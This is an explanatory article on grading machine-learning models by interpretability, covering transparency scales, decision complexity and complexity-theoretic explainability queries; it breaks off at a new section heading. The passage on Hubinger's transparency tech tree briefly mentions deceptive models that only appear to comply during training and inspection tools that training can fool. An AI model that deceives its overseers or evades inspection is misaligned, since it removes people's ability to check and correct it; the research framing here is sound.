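# Ranking models by explainability and splitting black-box networks into task-specific sub-networks

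## Background: explainable models, black boxes and sub-networks

A machine-learning model is a calculation that turns an input into an output, and a computer works out its details from examples. It might turn a court record into a risk score, a photograph into a label, or the first half of a sentence into the next word. Some models fit on an index card, and a person can check by hand how they reach a result. Others contain billions of numbers, and even their makers cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. Some researchers study this difference by grading kinds of model on how well a person can understand them, from short lists of rules to large neural networks. Others look inside a single trained network for smaller networks, each responsible for one of the tasks the whole network can perform.

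Every model starts as a formula with unset parameters. During training, an algorithm searches for the parameter values that bring the model's outputs closest to known answers on a set of examples. These values stay fixed after training, and running the model is then arithmetic that a person could do by hand, given enough time.

### Three kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with five terms that estimates a person's risk of arrest within three years of release. The model adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for reaching a higher threshold of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 years old. It subtracts one point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two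 prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of every branch. The simplest kind is a rule list, in which each "yes" gives a prediction and each "no" leads to the next question. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The prediction for everyone else is no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, although they look like rules a person could have written without data.

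A neural network consists of connected units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. For example, suppose that one hidden neuron computes *a* − *b*, another computes *b* − *a*, both apply ReLU, and an output neuron adds their activations. Inputs of 5 and 3 give hidden activations of 2 and 0, and inputs of 3 and 5 give 0 and 2, so the output is 2 in both cases. This network uses six weights to compute the distance between two numbers, which no linear model can do.

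A model's type alone does not determine whether a person can understand it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In practice, though, networks are rarely compact. Christoph Molnar notes in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and nobody can follow how millions of weights interact.

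### Inside a language model

Much of the recent work on sub-networks concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of them are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts specific to transformers, and later studies build on its description. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list passes through the network as the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its own result to it. The stream only carries information between layers and does no processing itself.

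The processing happens in attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head can match the two occurrences, pick up the word that followed the first and carry "Sally" forward. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are ordinary layers of neurons, like the small network above but far wider, and transform the numbers at each position separately. The network then converts the final total into a score for every possible next token.

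These parts come in very different sizes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in each of five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons inside the blocks. Anyone dividing such a model must first decide what size of part to count.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses "component" to mean a place where computation happens, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron. A feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". A circuit connects features through components. Components are much easier to find than features because they are part of the network's design, while researchers have to propose features and then test them.

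### Secret models and complicated ones

The term "black box" can mean a model that its owner keeps secret or one that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and Rudin separates the two. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a secret model. The company does not publish the calculation, which draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from the documentation that the model would be interpretable if the company published it.

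Publishing a complicated model does much less to explain it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of the weights, training code, training configurations and data mixtures for Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters. Anyone can look up any of these parameters, but doing so does not show why the model ranks one next word above another.

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) adds technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. A programmer may understand the code that sorts loan applications when the applicants do not. Training can remove this kind of opacity, much as disclosure removes secrecy. Ranking models and splitting networks are aimed at the opacity that remains. In this narrower sense, a black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from input to output, even with full access to its numbers.

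One option is to replace such models with intrinsically interpretable ones. The three-rule list, for example, needs no separate explanation because its form serves as one. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behavior that a separate method produces after training. LIME, a widely used method that Sawant and Krejčí describe, makes small changes to one input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The user then studies the linear model instead of the original.

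Rudin objects that the explanation and the original are two different models. If they always agreed, the interpretable explanation could replace the original, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. Even where their outputs agree, the two may rely on different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

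The line between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is not sharp. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, counts as intrinsically interpretable, yet *Methods Overview* notes that users must process its coefficients after training to interpret them. The search for sub-networks also doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is post hoc because it happens after training and needs a separate method, but it examines the model's own weights rather than a stand-in. Lipton contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency (of the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm) but concedes that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are also meant to show what the parameters do.

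### Why neurons are awkward pieces

Explaining a network by writing down what each neuron stands for often fails because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that have to represent red, green and blue. If each neuron represents one color, the third color is left out. All three fit if red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). These are three arrows spread evenly around a circle, and mixtures are sums of the arrows, each scaled by the strength of its color. However, some colors then become indistinguishable. A dark red at a third of full strength and a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue both give (1/3, 0). This ambiguity disappears if no color may mix more than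 two of the three. Features can therefore share neurons as long as few of them are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learn this kind of arrangement through training. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all of them were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

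Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Evidence has accumulated since, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues now call it ample. Dividing a network is difficult in practice because a neuron may belong to several features. In the color example, setting the first neuron to zero removes red but also changes green and blue.

Neurons can still be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, the choice between "the keys are" and "the keys is".

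### Tasks, masks and overlap

Examples of tasks include subject-verb agreement, recognizing one class of image, performing one arithmetic operation and answering one type of question. In each case, a researcher can collect examples of the task and score the network on them. A sub-network is the subset of weights or units that performs the task, and it depends on the examples chosen. If a researcher identifies a sub-network for "addition" using only two-digit sums, it is strictly a sub-network for two-digit sums.

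*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a sub-network with a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying each weight by its entry keeps those marked 1 and deletes those marked 0. If the masked network still performs the task, the remaining weights are sufficient for it. Swapping the zeros and ones deletes the sub-network and keeps everything else, so any drop in performance shows how much the network relied on it. Removing part of a network to see what stops working is called ablation. Li and Subramani ablate larger parts (heads, MLP blocks and neurons) by holding their activations at zero. A less drastic method, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value on another input.

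A very small network can show how two sub-networks can interfere with each other. It has inputs *a* and *b*, hidden units *h1* and *h2*, and an output for each of two tasks. Task A is to compute *a* + *b*, and task B is to compute 2*a*. The network has five weights, and for simplicity its units only add, without ReLU.

| Connection | Weight | Mask for task A | Mask for task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *h1* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
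| *b* to *h2* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *h1* to output A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *h2* to output A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *h1* to output B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the hidden activations are 3 and 4, output A is 7 and output B is 6. Task A needs four weights and task B needs two, and the only one they share is the connection from *a* to *h1*.

Two measures express this overlap. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared elements by the number that appear in either set, which here gives 1/5. Intersection over minimum divides that same number of shared elements by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1/2. The second measure matters when the sets differ in size. If a sub-network of 10 weights lies entirely inside one of 100, IoU is only 1/10, which makes them look nearly independent, but intersection over minimum is 1.

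The measured overlap also depends on whether one counts weights or hidden units. Task A uses both hidden units and task B uses only *h1*, so an IoU computed over hidden units is 1/2 instead of 1/5, and intersection over minimum rises to 1. Csordás and colleagues count weights because, in their view, the weights do the computing and a unit can simply pass values along, so two tasks can share a unit without sharing any computation.

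If we ablate task A by deleting its four weights, only the connection from *h1* to output B remains. Nothing reaches *h1* any more, so output B is 0 whatever the inputs. Deleting B's two weights instead lowers output A from 7 to 4, because it still receives *b* but not *a*. If we delete just the three weights that only A uses, output B stays at 6. An experimenter who saw only the first result might conclude that the two tasks use the same sub-network, although B failed because of the single weight they share. Csordás and colleagues therefore warn that inverting a mask can isolate only sub-networks that share no weights.

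In this small case the split does explain something, because task B's part of the network amounts to "take *a* and double it", a linear model with one term. It is far from obvious that anything similar happens in a network with billions of weights, where the part that performs a task may itself be too large to follow, or may overlap with everything else. We therefore need to ask how explainable a given kind of model is, and whether an opaque one can be divided into parts that are easier to explain.

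## Scales that grade models from transparent to opaque

A model can be easy to understand in one respect and hard in another. A person may be able to redo a calculation without knowing what the inputs stand for, or may know what every input means but have thousands of them to follow. Lipton objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying in what sense, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Later surveys treated the three kinds as ordered levels and placed each common type of model on that scale. Other researchers built different scales, and the same model often ranks differently from one to another.

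### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its prediction by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude. Simulatability may also come in two versions, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction, because a large model can still make each prediction quickly. A full tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 questions, but any one prediction uses only ten, so someone could check a prediction in a minute without understanding the tree as a whole. This is why Lipton does not consider even trees inherently interpretable.

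A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent patients whose blood pressure exceeds a certain value. The requirement rules out even small models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Lipton also warns that a readable weight can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If the people most at risk are the most likely to get vaccinated, a model without those inputs can make the vaccine look harmful.

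*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points to a related problem with correlated inputs. Suppose a linear model receives a person's height in both centimeters and inches. It can put all the weight on one, or split it between the two in any proportion, and make the same predictions. The individual weights then reveal little about how much height matters.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface, which gives the model's error for every setting of its parameters. They can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on a dataset they have not seen. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because their training relies on heuristics that work well for reasons researchers do not fully understand. A linear model with 10,000 anonymous inputs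 can have this guarantee and still be neither simulatable nor decomposable.

### The ladder of model classes

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) kept Lipton's terms but nested them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A model too large to simulate is still decomposable if a person can understand each part without additional tools. If the parts are too complicated for that, the model can only be algorithmically transparent. Models that lack even algorithmic transparency are opaque and need post-hoc explanations.

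| Model class | How it predicts | Why it stands where it does | What demotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Adds up weighted inputs | Simulatable at best: the form is rigid, and a person can keep track of a few readable inputs | Many inputs and interactions; engineered inputs that users cannot read |
| Decision trees | Follow yes-or-no questions to a prediction | Simulatable at best: a small tree requires no mathematical background | Growth in size, then complex relations between inputs |
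| *k*-nearest neighbors | Takes a vote among the *k* stored examples most similar to the new case | Simulatable at best: the method resembles judging by past cases | Many variables or a large *k*, then a similarity measure too complex to break down |
| Rule learners | Apply if-then rules | Simulatable at best: the rules are close to ordinary human reasoning | More rules, or longer ones |
| Additive models | Add up one curve per input | Simulatable at best: users can inspect the effect of each input separately | Complex interactions between inputs, or a further function applied to the total |
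| Bayesian networks | Compute probabilities from a graph of linked variables | Simulatable at best: the graph displays which variables depend on which | Too many linked variables, then variables too complex to interpret |
| Tree ensembles | Combine the predictions of many trees | Opaque: the combination loses the transparency of the single trees | Already at the bottom |
| Support vector machines | Draw a boundary between classes, fixed by selected training examples | Opaque: they fail all three levels | Already at the bottom |
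| Neural networks | Pass inputs through layers of weighted sums | Opaque: they have a huge number of parameters, and heuristic training on an error surface nobody can fully observe | Already at the bottom |

In the survey, these grades also depend on the audience. Non-experts may need charts to follow logistic regression, and the wording matters too. In one study that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite, users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies (such as "3 out of 10 people").

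The grading is uneven because size and readability decide where a tree or a linear model stands, but a multi-layer network is classed as opaque at any size. The survey counts a single artificial neuron as simulatable. Yet the earlier six-weight network for the distance between two numbers ranks at the bottom, although anyone can run it by hand in seconds. A tree with a million nodes ranks above it because Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, describe the six classes at the top of the table as "always algorithmically transparent". Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, give a shorter version of the same table and acknowledge more openly that the split between transparent and opaque classes is a convention, which holds partly because people rarely use single-neuron networks in practice.

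Nesting the levels also causes a problem because it assumes that every simulatable model is decomposable. A linear model with two inputs that the data's owner has anonymized as V1 and V2 is a counterexample. Anyone can simulate it, but outsiders can't explain what its parts mean, so it doesn't fit any level of the scale.

The scale also hides a trade-off that Lipton describes, because it can only count choosing a linear model over a deep network as a gain in transparency. To match the accuracy of deep networks, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, whereas networks can use nearly raw data that is easy to understand. Someone who chooses the linear model then gains algorithmic transparency but loses some decomposability.

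Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, treat the three properties as separate dimensions and give each method one main label. Decision trees are simulatable, linear and additive models are decomposable, and nearest neighbors are algorithmically transparent. They do not turn these labels into a ranking. They believe nobody can consistently and objectively compare interpretability across such different classes, so their benchmark compares the methods mainly on predictive performance.

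### Two meanings of algorithmic transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also redefined the lowest level. Lipton's definition concerns how training finds the parameters, while theirs concerns whether a user can understand how the model gets from an input to an output. Belle and Papantonis follow the newer definition, as do Bennetot and colleagues. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) keeps the older one and counts a model as algorithmically transparent if mathematicians can investigate its training. *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on a redesigned artificial neuron, requires the user to understand both how the algorithm generates the parameters and how the model produces its output.

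Ordinary decision-tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose each question because it looks best at that moment. One of the newer methods that Billa and colleagues tested instead searches for a provably optimal tree. If both methods return the same tree, a user can follow its predictions equally well whichever method produced it. The two cases differ only under Lipton's definition, because only one training procedure comes with a proof.

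The surveys that adopted the new definition apply it inconsistently. Belle and Papantonis give nearest neighbors as their example of an algorithmically transparent method because its procedure is clear: find the most similar stored example and copy its class. A neural network should pass the same test, since running one is just arithmetic. They say it fails because its error function is hard to understand and training only approximates a solution, but both reasons concern training rather than how the network produces an output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also mix the two. They define algorithmic transparency by how a model gets from input to output, then use the error surface of linear models to justify placing them at that level.

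Neither meaning reproduces the table when used consistently. If the test is how the model is trained, support vector machines should pass, because their standard training problem is convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the best possible. If a clear prediction procedure is enough, neural networks pass too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also require that mathematical analysis can fully explore the model, but this requirement is hard to apply without a measure of how far analysis can get. Barceló and colleagues later proposed one, based on how hard it is to compute answers to precise questions about a model.

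### White, gray and black boxes

In a simpler vocabulary from software engineering, a program is a white box if the examiner knows its inner logic and a black box if not. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) applies these terms to models, classing decision trees, linear regression and Bayesian networks as white boxes, and deep networks, support vector machines and large language models as black boxes. Mumuni and Mumuni use "white box" for much the same types of model. They also chart accuracy rising as interpretability falls, a trade-off that Rudin disputes.

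Authors define "gray box" differently. In the 2024 framework, a gray box combines white-box and black-box models. Bennetot and colleagues built one to classify images. A neural network turns a photograph into a description of the object's parts, and a logistic regression names the object from that description. A user can see how the parts led to the name, but not how the network recognized the parts. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) instead uses "gray box" for any model between the two extremes. It acknowledges that the labels are sometimes subjective and that a white-box model can become less transparent, for example when a linear model has many features.

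The same colors can also describe how much access someone has to a model, so a deep network that is classed as a black box by type is a white box to anyone who holds its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. Gray-box access adds limited internal information, such as some neuron activations. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the weights, and allows the auditor to train the model further. Documentation, source code and training data belong to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

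The meaning of "transparent" has shifted similarly in writing about language models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, calls models transparent if their developers disclose the architecture and parameters. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) recommends judging the openness of the weights, the data and the training pipeline separately, since a developer may publish only some of them.

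*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, for a maximum of 42 points. Apertus 70B received 38 points and Apertus 8B received 32. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 120B both received 31, although GPT-OSS 120B is about a hundred times larger. Such scores help buyers who need to know where a model came from, but they measure only disclosure.

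### Systems that supply symbols with their answers

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) sorts systems by what the user receives. The user of an opaque system can't tell how it maps inputs to outputs, because the mapping is secret or too complex to follow. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand the mathematical mapping. A comprehensible system supplies symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output to help the user relate the output to the input.

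Interpretable and comprehensible systems both improve on opaque ones, but the three types don't form a strict ranking, since a comprehensible system may itself be opaque inside. Doran and colleagues compare interpretable and comprehensible systems to a doctor explaining a diagnosis to different people. With a patient, the doctor cites a few high-level indicators and leaves out how the tests work. With colleagues, the same doctor can give the technical reasoning that leads from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis.

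*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls the opaque variety a "communicating black box". *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) considers the distinction unnecessary in practice, because opacity limits how accurately an explanation can describe a system, and a measure of the explanation's accuracy therefore already covers the problem. This argument is reasonable as long as someone measures that accuracy, since a user who receives only a plausible explanation can't tell whether it is accurate.

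Doran and colleagues consider both kinds of system inadequate because the user still has to assemble the explanation, and two users with different background knowledge may draw different conclusions from the same symbols. Doran and colleagues propose a fourth category, "truly explainable" systems, in which a reasoning engine would combine the symbols with a knowledge base about the subject to produce the line of argument.

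### Decision complexity, and a case where the scales disagree

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) defines decision complexity, a measure for comparing different classes of model. Existing counts, such as leaves in a tree or nonzero coefficients in a regression, are only meaningful within one class. Decision complexity is the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. For a tree, this is the number of nodes, including leaves, and for a forest, it is the total number of nodes in all its trees. A regression scores one per input, plus one if it has a constant term. A neural network scores one per connection. Nearest neighbors scores one per training example, because a person following the method would have to compare the new case with every stored one.

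Surveys disagree about how explainable support vector machines are. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists them among transparent methods and Doran and colleagues call them interpretable, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put them at the bottom of their scale. Jo and colleagues' counting rules help explain why. A support vector machine compares cases using a function called a kernel. With a linear kernel, the boundary between classes is a weighted sum, and Jo and colleagues count one coefficient per input, as in a regression. With a Gaussian kernel, they count every training example that helps to fix the boundary, which may be thousands. Some support vector machines are therefore easy to explain and others hard, so a single grade for all of them cannot be right.

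Suppose a bank can choose between two models that judge loan applications from ten inputs. One is a full decision tree with six levels of questions, which has 63 questions and 64 leaves. The other is a neural network with five hidden neurons and one output, which has 50 connections into the hidden layer and 5 out of it. The tree has a decision complexity of 127 and the network 55, so the network counts as less than half as complex. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would rank them the other way, with the tree at least algorithmically transparent and the network opaque.

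Checking a single prediction takes less work with the tree than with the network. An applicant who wants to check a rejection needs to answer six questions with the tree, whereas the network requires 55 multiplications and 49 additions. Jo and colleagues' definition gives the tree a value of 127, even though one prediction uses only six questions and one leaf, because their counting rule includes the branches the applicant never reached. Counting every branch makes sense for someone who wants to review the bank's whole policy, but not for someone who wants to check one decision.

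The count also doesn't reflect what each counted item means. A node in the tree might test whether income exceeds a certain amount, which a loan officer can discuss or challenge. Each hidden neuron combines all ten inputs and may not correspond to anything a loan officer could name. The tree is clearly more decomposable, even though it has more parts. Jo and colleagues claim only to quantify part of simulatability, and the measure is useful within that limit.

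### Grading the understanding instead of the model

The eight levels in AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* grade what researchers can find out about a model, whereas most of the other scales are about its architecture. Hubinger lists three ways to obtain a transparent model: inspect it after training, reward transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand. He largely sets aside the third because he doubts that it can lead all the way to the understanding that safety requires.

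The central distinction is between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding a chosen piece of the model, such as what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to settle questions about the whole model, such as whether a certain mechanism exists anywhere in it. The second is much harder to achieve, because explaining a hundred heads doesn't show what the remaining ones do.

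At the lowest level, researchers understand most of the important components of a finished model. At level two, they also understand how training produced those components. At level three, their tools stay accurate even when a developer trains the model to score well on them, which is difficult because training may improve the scores without changing what the tools were supposed to detect. Levels four to six require the same three abilities for worst-case questions, but only for models that do not try to evade inspection. Levels seven and eight cover deceptive models, which only appear to comply during training.

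Hubinger orders these steps by a personal estimate of their difficulty and does not expect progress to follow them neatly. In 2022, the post described work on individual components as the most tractable, with scale as the main obstacle. It reported some progress on understanding training and essentially none on level three.

### Where a language model with published weights falls

A language model whose weights anyone can download gets very different grades on these scales.

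| Scale | Place of a language model with published weights |
|---|---|
| Lipton's three properties | Fails all three, although its inputs are readable words |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Opaque, like every multi-layer network |
| White, gray or black box by type | Black box |
| White, gray or black box by access | White box |
| Openness and documentation | Transparent in *Tracing the Data Trail*; 31 of 42 points for GPT-OSS 120B in *MÖVE* |
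| Doran and colleagues | Opaque inside; comprehensible if it supplies helpful words with its answer |
| Decision complexity | Billions |
| Hubinger's tech tree | No fixed place, since the grade depends on what researchers have learned |

Language models most clearly fail the test of simulatability. A model with 2 billion weights needs very roughly one multiplication per weight to predict a token. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 63 years to predict that one token, which is not a "reasonable time" on any plausible reading.

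A model's grade on Doran and colleagues' scale depends on how people use the model. A chatbot that gives reasons along with its answer would seem to qualify as comprehensible, because the reasons are symbols that relate the answer to the question. But Lipton warns that a system trained to imitate human explanations may produce plausible ones that do not describe how it reached its decision, in which case the chatbot would still be a black box to the user.

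The tech tree is the only one of these scales on which a network can move up without any change to its weights, published documents or outputs. Finding a sub-network for a task would count as progress on this scale, but how much depends on what researchers claim about the sub-network. They need to understand only certain heads to show that those heads contribute to subject-verb agreement, which is best-case transparency. Showing that nothing else in the network contributes would require them to account for all the other parts as well.

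## Ranking models by how hard questions about them are to compute

Most researchers would call a decision tree more interpretable than a neural network, but the usual scales justify that order partly by convention. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason. They define an explainability query as a precise question about a model's output, such as "what is the smallest change to this loan application that would reverse the rejection?", and work out how much computation it takes to answer the query for each class of model. If a query is easier to answer for trees than for networks, trees are more interpretable with respect to that query.

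### Four queries about one lending rule

Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has both a steady job and savings. If *x1*, *x2* and *x3* stand for the home, the job and the savings, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is "*x1*, or both *x2* and *x3*".

A perceptron, which is a linear model with a threshold, can express this rule with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, so that it approves an applicant if 2*x1* + *x2* + *x3* is at least 2. A decision tree can express the same rule by checking home ownership first. It approves homeowners, rejects applicants with neither a home nor a job, and bases the decision for everyone else on savings.

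The applicant (1, 1, 0) has a home and a job but no savings, so the total is 3 and the application is approved. This applicant can illustrate each of the four queries that Barceló and colleagues study.

| Query | What it asks | Answer for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Can flipping at most *k* inputs change the output? | Yes for *k* = 1: without the home, the total falls to 1 |
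| Minimum sufficient reason | Can at most *k* of the applicant's values guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Yes for *k* = 1: the home alone brings the total to 2 |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Does a given set of values guarantee the output? | "Has a home" does; "has a job but no savings" does not |
| Counting completions | If only some values are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive output? | Three of four, if the lender knows only that the applicant has a job |

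In the last row, the four possible combinations of home and savings give totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three of these reach the threshold. If all four are equally likely, an applicant with a job has a 75% chance of approval.

The tree and the perceptron give the same answers to all four queries because they compute the same function. The form of the model affects only how much work it takes to find the answers. With three inputs there are eight possible applicants, so anyone can check them all. With 60 inputs there are more than 10^18, and a computer checking a billion per second would need over 36 years.

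### Measuring difficulty

A polynomial-time method avoids this explosion because its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take a very long time. Minimum change required belongs to NP because the changed input is the proof, and anyone can run the model on it to see that the output differs. In coNP, every "no" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a single rejected homeowner would refute the claim that owning a home is sufficient.

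Harder problems involve deciding whether a single choice works in every possible case. They make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Minimum sufficient reason has this form. Even after guessing the right set of values, one still has to show that no completion changes the output, which can take another long search. The class #P covers problems of counting solutions, such as counting completions.

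A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution and that Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still, but nobody has proved it. The ranking depends on these beliefs. Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type and is at least as hard as every problem in a more difficult class for the second.

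### Trees and linear models against networks

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons, multilayer networks with ReLU neurons, and free binary decision diagrams. The diagrams generalize decision trees by allowing branches to merge, though no path tests the same input twice. All the table's results for diagrams also hold for ordinary decision trees.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
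|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks rank worst because they can compute any logical formula, so questions about networks include the hard questions about formulas. One ReLU neuron can compute "not *x*" as ReLU(1 − *x*), and another can compute "all *n* inputs are 1" by adding them up and subtracting *n* − 1. Suppose a network encodes a formula and outputs 0 on some input. Deciding whether any change to the input would make it output 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

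Perceptrons are easier because each input moves the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and flip them in that order until it reverses. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it can fix inputs in the same order until the rest can no longer reverse the decision.

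In a tree, each leaf covers a separate group of inputs. A computer can compare the applicant with the path to every leaf that has the opposite label and count the disagreements. The lender's tree has a rejection leaf for people with a job but neither a home nor savings, and the applicant (1, 1, 0) differs from that path in only one place. Counting the approved applicants is just as simple. The homeowners' leaf covers four of the eight possible applicants and the leaf for people with a job and savings covers one, so the lender approves five.

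Trees and perceptrons each have one query that is hard for them and easy for the other. For trees, it is finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision. The values in a sufficient reason must together block every path to an opposite leaf, and one value may block several paths, so choosing the fewest values is a covering problem with no known fast solution. For perceptrons, the hard query is counting completions, which is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its capacity. The theory is therefore consistent with the common view that both classes are more interpretable than networks, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Similarly, trees and linear models can both reach the top level of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' ladder.

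Perceptrons and networks have the same rating for counting in the table, but a finer analysis shows that counting is easier for perceptrons. If a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count the completions in polynomial time. For other weights, it can efficiently approximate the count to any chosen precision. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks.

### Shallow and deep networks

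These complexity classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results for networks already apply to networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem as a small number *k* and describes how the number of steps depends on *k*. One method might take about 2^*k* × *n* steps on a problem of size *n*, and another *n*^*k* steps. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the first needs about a million steps and the second needs 10^30.

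This theory has its own hierarchy of classes. Barceló and colleagues use a version based on logic circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, and each level allows a deeper circuit than the one below. They proved that minimum change required belongs to level 10 for networks with 6 layers, and is at least as hard as every problem in level 11 for networks with 36 layers. If the levels differ in difficulty, as specialists assume, the 6-layer networks are strictly more interpretable for this query.

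The result applies to networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons. It also needs a large difference in depth. The general version compares 3*t* + 3 layers with 9*t* + 27, so it doesn't separate 6 layers from 12, for example. Still, it is more detailed than the ranking of model classes, which puts all multi-layer networks at the bottom, because it distinguishes some of these networks by depth.

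### Ensembles and rule lists

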